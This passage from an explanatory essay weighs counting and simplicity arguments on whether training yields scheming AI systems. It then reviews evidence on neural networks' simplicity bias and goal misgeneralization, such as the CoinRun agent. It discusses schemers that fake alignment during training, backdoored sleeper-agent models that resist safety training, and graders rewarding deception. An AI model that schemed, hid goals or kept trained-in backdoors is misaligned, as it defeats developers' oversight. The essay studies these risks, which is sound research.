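$$\frac{2^{L-K}}{2^{L}} = 2^{-K}$$

This is the weight Solomonoff's method gives to a program of K bits. Giving every program of length L the same probability therefore amounts to preferring functions with short programs. This kind of count predicts that a network will find the line, as networks usually do.

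Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, applies the same reasoning to goals in a comment on the essay. The counting argument is that "the goal is aardvark", "the goal is abacus" and so on far outnumber "the goal is helpfulness". The simplicity argument is that "the goal is", with nothing after it, is a shorter description than "the goal is helpfulness", and a program that reads its goal from whatever bits come next in memory will have a random goal. Byrnes concludes that counting and simplicity are two ways of looking at one argument.

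Carlsmith warns against equating a hypothesis's prior probability with the simplicity of the algorithm it describes. If most of the systems that do well are schemers, then "training produces a schemer" is simple in the trivial sense of being probable beforehand, but it doesn't follow that any particular schemer has a simpler algorithm than a non-schemer. For example, if a goal that takes K bits to describe has a prior of 2⁻ᴷ, then 2²⁰ scheming goals of 30 bits each are together about a thousand times likelier than one honest goal of 20 bits, even though each scheming goal is more complicated.

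Critics doubt that counting programs has much to do with neural networks. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher whose memo *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) grew out of a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay, argues that a repaired counting argument would have to estimate how much of a network's parameter space leads to scheming. The repaired argument avoids the false prediction about overfitting, but making this estimate is much harder than counting functions, because very many parameter settings can produce the same behaviour. Turner notes that Hubinger agrees researchers don't understand the parameter space well enough to do this effectively.

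### One circle, three probabilities

Besides objecting to counting functions, Belrose and Pope reject the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. They say it gives the right answer for dice because people make dice to land on each face equally often. Even with dice, the answer depends on how we list the outcomes. If we gave every orientation in space the same probability, we would expect dice to come to rest on their corners. If we listed only "it happens" and "it doesn't happen", every event would have a probability of one half.

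A puzzle by Joseph Bertrand, the mathematician whose formula Hall applied to Mercury, shows how serious this is. Draw a triangle with three equal sides so that its corners lie on a circle. Then draw a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? There are at least three ways to work it out:

- **Choose the two ends at random.** Turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first end. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if the other end falls on the arc opposite that corner. The probability is 1/3.
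- **Choose the distance from the centre at random.** Each side of the triangle is half a radius from the centre, and chords closer to the centre are longer. The distance is equally likely to be more or less than half a radius, so the probability is 1/2.
- **Choose the midpoint at random inside the circle.** The chord is longer than a side if its midpoint falls within half a radius of the centre. That region is a circle with half the radius and therefore a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

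The calculations are all correct, but each treats something different as equally likely, so the question has no single answer until someone says how to draw the chord.

A forum post from May 2026 argues that claims about the space of possible AI goals have the same problem. Suppose training could produce a system that wants what its developers want, a reward-seeker, or a schemer with any of 998 goals. If all 1,000 goals are equally likely, the chance of a schemer is 99.8 percent. If the three kinds of system are equally likely, it is about 33 percent. If "schemes" and "doesn't scheme" are equally likely, it is 50 percent. According to the post, estimating what share of goals is dangerous means reducing very complicated minds to points in a simpler space, which can distort proportions as badly as a flat map that makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa.

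One reader replied that in almost any such space, goals that include human happiness will take up a tiny share unless someone builds them in. The post's author answered that this is another counting argument, this time about spaces. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse, perhaps very few produce legs, yet evolution has produced clever animals with legs many times because legs were useful. We don't know whether training could favour safe goals as reliably. The reader's point is also about goals that would be bad for people, which an AI can have without scheming.

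Indifference can still be useful despite the paradox. Carlsmith asks how likely it is that a particular resident of a town of a thousand people committed a murder, if all we know is that one of the residents did. Almost everyone would say about one in a thousand, and someone who rejects indifference altogether has to explain that answer. But a town is already divided into people, and nobody has shown that the possible results of training are already divided into goals.

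### Whether there is a goal to compare

The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed applying the principle only to things that explain other things. This limited version could rescue the counting argument for scheming. If an AI's goal explains its behaviour, we may spread our probability evenly over goals but not over behaviours, and the parallel with overfitting no longer holds. Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's proposal, but they also try to block this reply by denying that goals explain behaviour in this way.

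People who hold this view reject the idea that an AI has one part that stores its goal and a separate part that works out how to achieve whatever goal is stored there. They expect AIs to learn a large collection of habits, each triggered by different situations, which people may then find it convenient to sum up as a goal. If this view is right, comparing the simplicity of a schemer's goal with that of an honest system's goal means comparing two summaries of behaviour, and neither summary is a part of the network that SGD could have made simpler.

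One argument for this view is that a general-purpose engine has to keep information useful for many possible goals, while a network trained for one job can drop what it doesn't need and take shortcuts.

Belrose and Pope also argue that even if a system has a real internal objective, knowing this might not help much in predicting what the system does. For example, a hospital computer could use a language model to propose plans for an operation and a second network to estimate the risk that each plan will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, then pick the plan with the lowest estimate. This computer would have a simple internal objective. If it considered vastly more plans, they would expect it to pick ones that happen to fool the second network, such as cleaning the operating room again and again and never operating, rather than start blackmailing the hospital's managers to prevent lawsuits.

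Another of their examples comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies, which are also small black dots. If almost every small black dot the frog meets is a fly, natural selection can't favour frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at dots. Fodor took this to be a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope conclude instead that there is no precise fact about what the frog is aiming at. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, which is easier than giving them a precise aim, and Belrose and Pope think the same is true of SGD and the models it trains.

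This conclusion is less reassuring about scheming, because a schemer would misbehave in situations that training did not include. One reader compared this to human evolution, which favoured people who had children but has not stopped South Korea's fertility rate from falling to 0.78 births per woman in modern conditions.

Carlsmith replies that explicit goals plainly explain some human behaviour. People buy a ticket to New York because they want to go there and know that the flight will take them. He thinks an AI that reasons about its goals in this way has goals in a strong enough sense, but he agrees that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if AIs had goals only in a looser sense. Replying to another critic, the essay's side said it had not meant to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals.

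Carlsmith accepts a more moderate version of the point. Suppose an AI's motives are a messy mix of habits and impulses that mostly concern the task in front of it. To turn it into a schemer, SGD would have to redirect the whole mix towards the distant future, and perhaps add machinery that connects that future to scoring well in training now. That would be harder than changing a goal stored separately from the rest of the AI. So the messier an AI's motives are, the harder it may be for SGD to make it a schemer, whether or not it has goals.

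### What the essay adds about simplicity

Belrose and Pope treat simplicity arguments more briefly. They point out that "simple" may be just another word for "likely", as in Carlsmith's trivial sense. The alternative is to study the biases networks actually have, and they think the evidence on those biases points away from scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, but a schemer must change its behaviour drastically when it notices subtle signs that it could succeed. They also say that a deep network works like a collection of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning difficult. The essay only sketches these points, and a system that writes out its reasoning before acting can take many more steps than a single pass through the network allows.

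Hubinger cites his own experiments as evidence against the idea that training tends to remove deceptive reasoning. He and his colleagues trained language models to behave badly when a particular cue appeared. Later safety training removed the behaviour from small models but not from large ones. Turner objects that the researchers trained the behaviour into the models on purpose, so the result is little evidence about deception that arises as a means to some other goal.

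Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument. An overfitting network could give the same answer to every new problem, which is very simple, so a bias towards simplicity should favour overfitting. This is less convincing than their parody of the counting argument, because the network must also match the training data, which in the addition example means storing 992 sums. Picking out one of 19,999 possible answers takes about 14.3 bits, so the answers alone would take about 14,000 bits, whereas a program that adds is only a few lines long. Carlsmith also doubts that it is simple to fit the training data and then switch to a completely different function. The success of networks on new problems is strong evidence that SGD doesn't pick functions at random, but it is compatible with a bias towards simple functions and may be evidence for one.

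### Weak evidence or none

Several readers agreed with much of the essay but thought its title went too far. One called both versions of the counting argument weak but thought it was too early to give a figure as low as 0.1 percent. A defender of the essay replied that people may reasonably say "no evidence" when they mean a negligible amount.

That amount matters less than it might seem, because rejecting an argument for scheming doesn't provide evidence against scheming. Suppose someone puts the chance of scheming at 5 percent without the counting argument, and thinks the argument doubles the odds. Their estimate rises to about 9.5 percent if they accept the argument, and returns to 5 percent if they then reject it. To get down to 0.1 percent, they would need to think that little else supports scheming, or that something about training works strongly against it.

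Belrose and Pope believe both, but Carlsmith replies that they leave out some of the main arguments. Training might give an AI an ambitious long-term goal before the AI understands that it is in training. Or, once it understands, making it a schemer might be the easiest way for SGD to improve its score. Both arguments are about the path training takes, although Carlsmith grants that the large number of scheming goals makes them more plausible. Graders might also reward deception by mistake, which would require neither a count of goals nor a bias towards simplicity.

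Turner's conclusion is narrower than Belrose and Pope's. He says in the memo that counting arguments provide roughly no evidence that a language model will become a schemer after ordinary pretraining and a little training on human feedback. He does not argue that AI will be safe, and he sets aside systems that developers deliberately train to act on their own. A reader asked about an AI trained for an extremely long time with reinforcement learning, with rewards for results across many kinds of task. Turner replied that this could be a very bad idea, since "you train for agency, you might well get agency", though he still did not think it obvious that the training would end in disaster.

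### What the history of science adds

These critics don't appeal to the record of simple theories in science, so applying it to their view is an inference. The record supports their distrust of rankings that people make without knowing the process. Crick, Griffith and Orgel counted correctly when they proposed the comma-free code, but they were wrong about how cells read RNA. A correct count of scheming goals could mislead us in the same way if we don't know how training selects among them.

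But a few famous failures don't show that such rankings carry no information when the process is unknown. Prout's hypothesis was false as he stated it, yet a chemist who gave its simple pattern no weight would have ignored a real clue to the structure of atoms.

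## Are neural networks biased towards simple functions?

Large networks rarely overfit, which Belrose and Pope used as evidence against counting arguments. The success of these networks also refuted an older simplicity-based forecast that a model with more parameters than data points would predict badly. According to Enrico Fermi, John von Neumann used to joke that he could fit an elephant with four parameters and make it wiggle its trunk with a fifth. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) quotes a standard textbook's warning that a model with no training error "will typically generalize poorly".

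The computer scientist Pedro Domingos questioned this kind of reasoning in 1999. He accepted that simple models are worth having because people can understand them, but denied that, when two models fit the training data equally well, the simpler one will generally predict better. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) reports that the network with the best results on new data had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the training data.

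In a paper presented in 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave photographs random labels, so that a dog might be labeled a truck. Standard image networks learned the random labels perfectly, so they clearly had enough capacity to memorize. Yet the same kind of network, trained on the true labels, classified new photographs well. The researchers concluded that nobody had a precise formal measure by which such enormous models were simple.

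A second surprise was double descent. The trade-off between bias and variance leads us to expect the error on new data to fall and then rise as a model gains parameters, forming a U-shaped curve. But *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes how the error can fall again if one keeps adding parameters after the model fits the training data perfectly. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew wide attention to this in 2019, although Wilson traces it back to at least 1989.

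Extra parameters can make a model less sensitive to errors in its data. Suppose a model must match one measurement, y = 1, and its only parameter is the weight on a feature whose value is 0.1. The weight has to be 10, so an error of 0.1 in the measurement changes it by 1. Now add a second parameter, the weight on a feature whose value is 1. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit, and the pair with the smallest sum of squares is about 0.1 and 0.99. If the method picks that pair, the same error changes neither weight by more than 0.1. The worst case is a model with just enough parameters to fit the data, because only one set of weights fits and the method has to use it, however large the weights are.

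So the forecast failed because it measured simplicity by counting parameters. A network with a billion parameters might still compute a simple function.

### Flexible models that prefer simple fits

Wilson argues that none of this required a new theory. In his account, a good learning method can represent almost anything but prefers some solutions to others that fit equally well. He calls this preference a soft inductive bias, and illustrates it with a curve that may use very high powers of x but pays a penalty for them:

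$$\text{loss} = \text{error on the data} + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

Here w_j is the coefficient of xʲ. If γ is 2, a coefficient of 1 on x adds 2 to the loss, and a coefficient of 1 on x¹⁵ adds 32,768. The fitted curve is therefore almost a line when the data lie along a line, but it can still use the higher powers to pass through every point when the data are pure noise. Wilson shows a curve with powers up to 150 doing both, much as Zhang's networks did. In another comparison, a penalized curve with powers up to 15 predicted at least as well as both a parabola and an unpenalized curve with the same powers, whether the data were few or many and whether the true pattern was simple or complicated.

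An old theorem makes the idea precise. Choose a code for describing models before seeing the data, and let K be the number of bits that the trained model takes in that code. If n is the number of independent training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{error rate on new cases} \le \text{training error rate} + \sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose a network fits a million yes/no examples perfectly and compresses to 10,000 bits. With δ at 0.05, its error rate on new cases is at most about 6 percent. A network that has memorized a million random labels has to store them, which takes about a million bits. The limit is then 59 percent, which guarantees nothing, since guessing is wrong only 50 percent of the time. The formula therefore separates the two cases that puzzled Zhang and colleagues. In practice,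 researchers use the size of the compressed file as K. Wilson cites one such limit, 16.6 percent, for a network with millions of parameters that sorts photographs into ten categories, a task where guessing is wrong 90 percent of the time.

Wilson also reports that larger networks often compress to smaller files after training than smaller networks do. He calls the reason an open question, but suggests that simple solutions take up a growing share of the possible parameter settings as a network grows. Some evidence for this comes from researchers who, instead of using SGD, drew parameters at random until a network fit the training data. That network predicted new data about as well as networks trained by SGD. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) points out that such guessing can succeed after relatively few tries only if the right function takes up a fairly large share of the settings.

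However, the theorem doesn't explain why simple models should be the good ones. It holds for any code fixed beforehand, including one that gives the shortest descriptions to the most irregular functions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) criticizes results for individual models on similar grounds, and concludes that "the choice of language is part of the inductive bias". Wilson's account depends on the fact that networks trained on real data have short descriptions in ordinary codes. This is the kind of fact Sober and Norton would ask for, and it needs evidence.

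### An experiment with 128 inputs

The most detailed evidence comes from Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They set out to answer a question the statistician Leo Breiman asked in 1995: "Why don't heavily parameterized neural networks overfit the data?"

They chose a problem small enough to analyse almost completely. The network receives seven yes/no inputs and gives a yes/no answer. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so a function is a list of 128 answers, and there are

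$$2^{128} \approx 3 \times 10^{38}$$

possible functions. The network has ten layers of 40 units each, enough to represent every one of them.

Before any training, they set the network's parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The share of settings that give a function f is its prior probability, P(f). If the network had no bias, each function would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and 100 million samples would almost certainly not produce any function twice. But some functions appeared again and again.

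To measure complexity they used Lempel-Ziv compression, which goes through a string and adds an entry to a dictionary for each new pattern. A list of 128 "no" answers needs very few entries, while the results of 128 coin flips need many. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity K rose, within a limit of the form

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where a and b are constants that don't depend on the function. Mingard and colleagues say that other measures of complexity give similar results.

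Earlier researchers had found this pattern too, but they had no good way to change the strength of the bias, so some other property of networks might have been responsible for the networks' success. Mingard and colleagues were able to change it by using units whose output follows an S-shaped curve called tanh. Each unit responds gradually to its inputs when the weights are small, but when they are large, a slight change in the input can flip a unit from one extreme to the other. Ten layers of such units turn small differences into large ones. Raising the typical size of the initial weights, σ, from 1 to 8 therefore weakened the bias towards simple functions without changing anything else about the network's design.

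They then trained both versions with a variant of SGD. For each target function, they gave the network the right answers for 64 of the 128 inputs, stopped training when it got all 64 right, and tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training answers perfectly, so the network's bias determined which one it learned. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for each target.

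The networks with σ = 1 made far fewer mistakes on simple targets than those with σ = 8. The σ = 1 networks most often learned a function somewhat simpler than the target, while the σ = 8 networks usually learned one that was more complicated. Both did badly on very complicated targets. A learner that picked at random among all the functions that fit the training data did no better than chance on any target.

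Another test addresses the old worry about too much capacity. Mingard and colleagues discarded every trained network whose function was more complicated than some cap, then raised the cap. The random learner's error rose steadily as they let in more complicated functions. The σ = 1 network's error barely changed once the cap was above the target's complexity, because the network rarely learned the more complicated functions, though it could have.

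They also asked how much of this came from SGD. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs matches all m random training examples with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. With 64 examples, a function that is wrong on 10 percent of inputs does so about once in 850 times. They multiplied the untrained network's prior over complexity by a factor of this kind to predict the complexity of the trained networks' functions, and the prediction was close for both values of σ. In this experiment, then, most of the bias was present before training, and SGD mainly preserved it.

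### When a strong bias is too weak

The σ = 8 network was still strongly biased towards simplicity. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability. It overfitted anyway, because there are so many complicated functions.

The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so about 2ᴷ functions have complexity K. Suppose the probability of each is proportional to 2⁻ˢᴷ, where s is the strength of the bias, as in the earlier calculation of odds for schemers. The total probability of all functions with complexity K is then proportional to

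$$2^{K} \times 2^{-sK} = 2^{(1-s)K}$$

If s is 1, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely. The σ = 1 network came close to this, with a nearly flat prior over complexity. If s is even slightly below 1, the total grows exponentially with K, and a random network will almost certainly compute something complicated.

An idealized calculation shows how this affects learning. Suppose the right function has a complexity of 30 bits, and compare it with the most complicated functions, which have a complexity of 128 bits. Nearly all of the 2¹²⁸ functions are about that complicated, and about 2⁶⁴ of them agree with 64 training answers by chance. The table gives their relative weights.

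| Strength of bias | The right function | One 128-bit function | All 128-bit functions that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 2⁻³⁰ | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻⁶⁴ |
| s = 0.5 | 2⁻¹⁵ | 2⁻⁶⁴ | 1 |

If s is 1, the right function is 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) times as likely as all the complicated functions combined. If s is 0.5, it is still more than 500 trillion times as likely as any one of them, but together they are about 33,000 times as likely as it is.

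Mingard and colleagues don't discuss the goals of AI systems, but the arithmetic matters for arguments about them. Before training, even the favoured network was about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity, so it didn't tend to produce the simplest one available. The training data then ruled out most of the complicated functions. Data can't rule out complicated scheming goals in the same way if all scheming goals lead to the same behaviour in training. If the number of these goals also doubles with each extra bit, a bias with s = 1 would make the goals of each length equally likely in total, and a weaker bias would make longer goals likelier. This counts against the prediction that a schemer will end up with something like the simplest possible goal, such as maximizing hydrogen, but not against the version of Hubinger's argument that adds up scheming goals of every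 length.

### Is the theorem trivial?

The limit on P(f) resembles the Levin bound, a theorem about program length. Carlsmith suspected that the Levin bound is not very informative, and its proof is short enough to check whether this is right.

Take someone who knows the network's design and how its parameters vary at random. Given enough computing time, they could work out the probability of every function and give the likeliest ones the shortest labels, as Morse code gives the shortest signal to the letter E. A function with a probability of 1/1,024 needs a label of about 10 bits, and in general the label takes about −log₂ P(f) bits. The label and a program for decoding it together describe the function. Its shortest description can't be longer than this one, so

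$$K(f) \le -\log_2 P(f) + c \quad\text{and therefore}\quad P(f) \le 2^{-K(f)+c}$$

where c is roughly the length of the decoding program.

The proof does not depend on neural networks. It applies equally to choosing one of the 2¹²⁸ functions by flipping a coin 128 times. Each function then has a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, and none takes much more than 128 bits to describe, so the bound holds even though the procedure has no bias. The bound also holds for the σ = 8 network, which overfits. The constant is another problem, because a program that computes the probabilities for a ten-layer network could easily be longer than 128 bits. The bound on every function in the experiment would then be about 1 or more and would rule out nothing.

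Carlsmith's suspicion therefore seems right about the theorem, at least as support for the claim that networks are unusually biased. Mingard and colleagues write that the bound applies to a much wider set of systems, and they present their measurements as consistent with it. The measurements add evidence that the theorem can't provide, because they show that the σ = 1 network has a flat prior over complexity, which requires simple functions to be common.

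Sterkenburg raises another worry about triviality. Any method of prediction corresponds to some way of assigning description lengths, because we can call whatever the method makes likely "short". Every learner then has a simplicity bias, including one that favours functions everyone else would call irregular. Sterkenburg also sees little use, or even meaning, in treating the network's prior as a stand-in for Solomonoff's universal one. The experiment avoids the triviality worry because it used a standard compression method that has nothing to do with how the network works, and the network could have failed the test, as the σ = 8 version partly did. But the experiment measured a bias towards lists of answers that compress well by that method, which is not enough to show a bias towards simplicity in general.

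A theorem that depended on how networks work would be more informative. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues for such a theorem, concluding that the ordinary practice of keeping a network's weights small already acts as a very strong preference for short algorithms. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) finds only "some indications" that modern models are biased towards short programs, and calls for research into how far successful architectures have this bias before training.

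### From small networks to large ones

One referee for *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* thought the experiment was far too small to support the paper's title. The referee wrote that nobody uses a ten-layer network with 40 units per layer on seven yes/no inputs, and that a more honest title would have asked whether networks of exactly that kind have an inbuilt Occam's razor. The referee still held this view after two rounds of replies.

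Mingard and colleagues answered that physicists learned a great deal about magnets from the Ising model, a grid of arrows that point up or down, although no real magnet is so simple. In their view, the toy problem keeps the feature that needs explaining, which is that the network can overfit in an astronomical number of ways but usually doesn't. They also had some evidence that size isn't critical. Calculations for an infinitely wide network gave nearly the same results, and so did a larger test with 128 inputs instead of seven.

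They also trained networks on handwritten digits and on small colour photographs. As in the toy problem, starting with larger weights or adding layers made the untrained networks favour more complicated functions and made the trained ones predict worse. But they couldn't list the possible functions for images, so they used a cruder measure of complexity and couldn't repeat the full calculation. The image results therefore fit the explanation but are a much weaker test of it.

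This reply works better for the experiment's question, why networks with huge capacity predict well at all, than for forecasts about large language models. Mingard and colleagues distinguish that question from why some networks predict better than others. They suggest that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training method adds to the simplicity bias present before training. If so, an untrained network's prior leaves out much of what makes language models capable, and it may also leave out much of what shapes their motives.

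The evidence is also mixed on whether larger networks have a stronger simplicity bias. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) found that making an untrained network wider had no effect on how complicated its functions were. Wilson, by contrast, cites work in which larger language models had a stronger simplicity bias. Both findings can be true, since the first concerns small networks with random weights and the second concerns language models, which differ from those networks in much more than width. But together they make it hard to say whether the bias will grow as developers build larger systems.

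P(f) also doesn't depend on how a network arrives at its answers. Two networks with different inner workings count as the same function if their answers match, so the experiment has no direct bearing on a network's goals or reasoning.

### A bias that designers can change

*Neural Redshift* is evidence that simplicity bias is not a general property of neural networks, so forecasters may not be able to assume it for whatever developers build next. Teney and colleagues filled many kinds of network with random weights, fed each one a grid of points, and drew the output as a grey image. The image is smooth if the output changes gradually and looks like static if the function is complicated. Three measures of the images' complexity agreed closely: how rapidly they fluctuated, how high a power of the inputs was needed to describe them, and how well they compressed.

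The result depended on the network's components. The ReLU, the simplest common type of unit, outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. Networks of ReLUs almost always computed simple functions, regardless of the number of layers or the size of the weights. With tanh or sine units, more layers or larger weights made the functions much more complicated. Two other common components, connections that let a signal skip a layer and a step that rescales the signals within each layer, tended to make the functions simpler. Multiplying signals together, which language models do often, tended to make them more complicated.

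Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference between slow and fast fluctuations. With random parameters, it produced functions that looked like white noise, and although SGD could train it, it was practically useless. Guessing parameters until the network fit the data had worked for ordinary networks but failed for this one. A good fit to the training data is therefore useful only if it comes from a design that makes suitable functions common.

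*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a computer search for the best type of unit for each task. The search could choose almost any curve for the unit's response, and it looked for curves that helped the network predict well on data it hadn't trained on. For sorting images into categories, the search improved very little on ReLUs, and when it started from a ReLU it ended up with a smoothed version that developers already use. But when the task was to output the category's number on a continuous scale for the same images, the new units did clearly better than ReLUs, and the networks computed more complicated functions.

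The same happened with tables of data, where ordinary networks often do worse than decision trees, which split cases by a series of thresholds. Across 16 such data sets, the new units closed the gap. On 22 arithmetic-like tasks, a single new type of unit raised average accuracy from 19.9 percent with ReLUs to 61.5 percent. Teney and colleagues conclude that the simplicity bias is very effective on average but doesn't suit every task, and that researchers arrived at it by trial and error, largely while trying to improve performance on images.

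This partly supports Hubinger's expectation that developers will move towards methods that favour simple algorithms, because such methods predict well. Developers seem to have done so for images. But they would move away from simplicity for the same reason wherever more complicated functions predict better, and they now train AI on far more than images.

The arithmetic tasks also show that ReLU networks favour functions whose output changes slowly, even over functions with very short programs. In one task in *Neural Redshift*, the network had to add whole numbers, take the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, and report whether the remainder was small. A one-line program can do this, but the right answer flips back and forth as the inputs increase, more often when the divisor is smaller. ReLU networks learned only the version with the largest divisor. With smaller divisors, they could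 fit the training data perfectly but still failed on new cases. Networks with some other units succeeded once Teney and colleagues had tuned them.

So a standard network can have difficulty finding a function even if a short program computes it. The networks in these experiments seem to favour functions that change gradually, which usually also have short descriptions. The evidence here suggests that when the two properties conflict, networks favour gradual change. This matters for the debate about scheming because Hubinger's argument is about the length of the algorithm, while Belrose and Pope appeal to the preference for gradual change. Evidence that networks favour gradual functions is not necessarily evidence that they favour goals with short descriptions.

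### Measurements on transformers

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design in which the network repeatedly combines information from different positions in a text. Some parts of a transformer push it towards simple functions and others towards complex ones, so its overall bias is hard to predict from the parts. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early language model, random weights instead of trained ones, then had it generate 100 tokens from a single random token. Averaged over 1,000 such sequences, the output was fairly repetitive and compressible, though a network with random weights might have produced text with no pattern. Replacing the network's standard units with tanh or sine units made the sequences more complicated, much as it did in the smaller networks.

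*Sometimes less is more* (2026) suggests that the bias can be strong enough to hinder learning. The paper studies parity, the question of whether an odd number of certain inputs are "yes". Parity is another function with a very short program and an answer that changes whenever any one of those inputs does. The paper describes recent experiments in which transformers had such an extreme bias towards simplicity that researchers could construct noisy data sets from which the transformers failed to learn.

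In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied their search for better units to transformers. They let the units adapt to one data set, then froze them and trained a new network with them, so that any gain had to come from the design. The gains were large on small algorithmic tasks. For example, networks learned to add four-digit numbers two to three times faster. But units that suited one task often did worse than the standard ones on another, which suggests that no single bias is best even among algorithmic tasks.

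The standard design was already close to the best they could find for language. On a collection of children's stories, the new units improved next-token prediction accuracy by less than one percentage point in most of the twelve network sizes they tried, but by over two points in the two largest. The gains were somewhat larger for computer code than for ordinary prose. Units tuned on one language data set worked about equally well on the others.

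The study examined which biases help a transformer learn but didn't measure how complicated the resulting functions were. Its results still make it unlikely that transformers have one all-purpose preference for short programs, since such a preference should have made addition and other simple algorithms easy to learn. Teney and colleagues add that their networks are tiny compared with the best language models, and that the effects of different designs may vanish with more data.

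## Does the simplest rule predict how a trained system generalizes?

Knowing that networks are biased towards simple functions on average isn't enough to predict which rule a particular network will learn. The usual forecast is that it will learn the simplest rule that fits its training data. Several experiments seem to test this forecast, but an experiment does so only if someone could have ranked the rules by simplicity before training, using a measure that might have ranked a different rule first. Once we know which rule a network learned, we can usually find a sense in which that rule was the simplest.

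### An agent that ran past the coin

Hubinger's example of an AI that runs to the edge of a video game instead of seeking the coin matches a real experiment. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and nothing else earned any. A program generated the levels, so the agent couldn't memorize a route, but the coin was always at the right end. "Run right" and "get the coin" therefore earned the same reward in training.

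When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.1 percent of levels. A program that only cycled through rightward moves got it in 55.5 percent, by running into it. The agent has become a standard example of right behaviour for the wrong reason, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites it as one.

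Before the result was known, someone could have argued that either rule was simpler. "Run right" doesn't require the agent to recognize a coin, but "get the coin" is about as short in English, and the coin is the only source of reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues write that running right "appears to be easier for the agent to learn", but they made that judgment after seeing the result. They expect agents to learn stand-ins for the intended goal that use simpler features, use features the network's inductive bias favours, or bring reward more often. Unless we can measure the bias separately, this expectation fits almost any outcome, because we can say that the bias favoured whatever the network learned.

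Their other games show the same difficulty:

- **Colour or shape.** An agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89 percent of the time. A person might have guessed this, because a single pixel is enough to show colour, but Langosco and colleagues did not rank the two features.
- **Keys or chests.** An agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. "Collect keys" is hardly simpler than "open chests". One reason Langosco and colleagues suggest for the result is that collecting keys is a less sparse goal, meaning that successes come more often.

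People foresaw failures of this kind. Matthew Barnett proposed the game with keys in 2019 to show that an agent's goal can differ from the one its developers intended, and one of the mazes came from an idea Hubinger published in 2020. But foreseeing that a system might learn some stand-in for the intended goal is easier than predicting which one it will learn.

The CoinRun agent's two components learned different rules from the same levels. The actor chooses moves, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable. If the actor had been aiming for the wall, it should have stopped there, but it ran through in all 114 trials. The critic had learned to value the wall, and the actor had learned to move right. A ranking of rules by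 simplicity could predict both only if it took into account what each component does.

### How few moved coins it took

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Running right was still a very good strategy in those conditions. If it hits about 55 percent of randomly placed coins by accident, as in the replication, it would have earned about

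$$0.98 + 0.02 \times 0.55 \approx 0.99$$

of the available reward. The agent could also have learned to run right except in the particular levels where the coin was somewhere else. Astronomically many rules of that sort fit the training levels, but they are more complicated than "get the coin" by almost any measure, and they would have failed in new levels. That the agent did much better than this is good evidence for the simplest-rule forecast, at least once the data had ruled out "run right".

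However, it is hard to predict how much variation is needed. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner. The agent still relied on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always worked.

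### Features ranked in advance

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) came much closer to a fair test in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, because they defined simplicity before training anything. They built artificial data with two classes and measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. The simplest features have one class at low values and the other at high values, so one piece is enough. In a more complex kind, the classes alternate in five bands, so the boundary needs four pieces.

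In one data set, each example had one simple feature and 49 five-band features, and any one of the 50 was enough to classify every example correctly. One could reasonably have predicted that a network would instead use all 50, because doing so leaves the widest gap between the classes. Mathematicians had proved that training produces the widest gap in simpler, linear networks.

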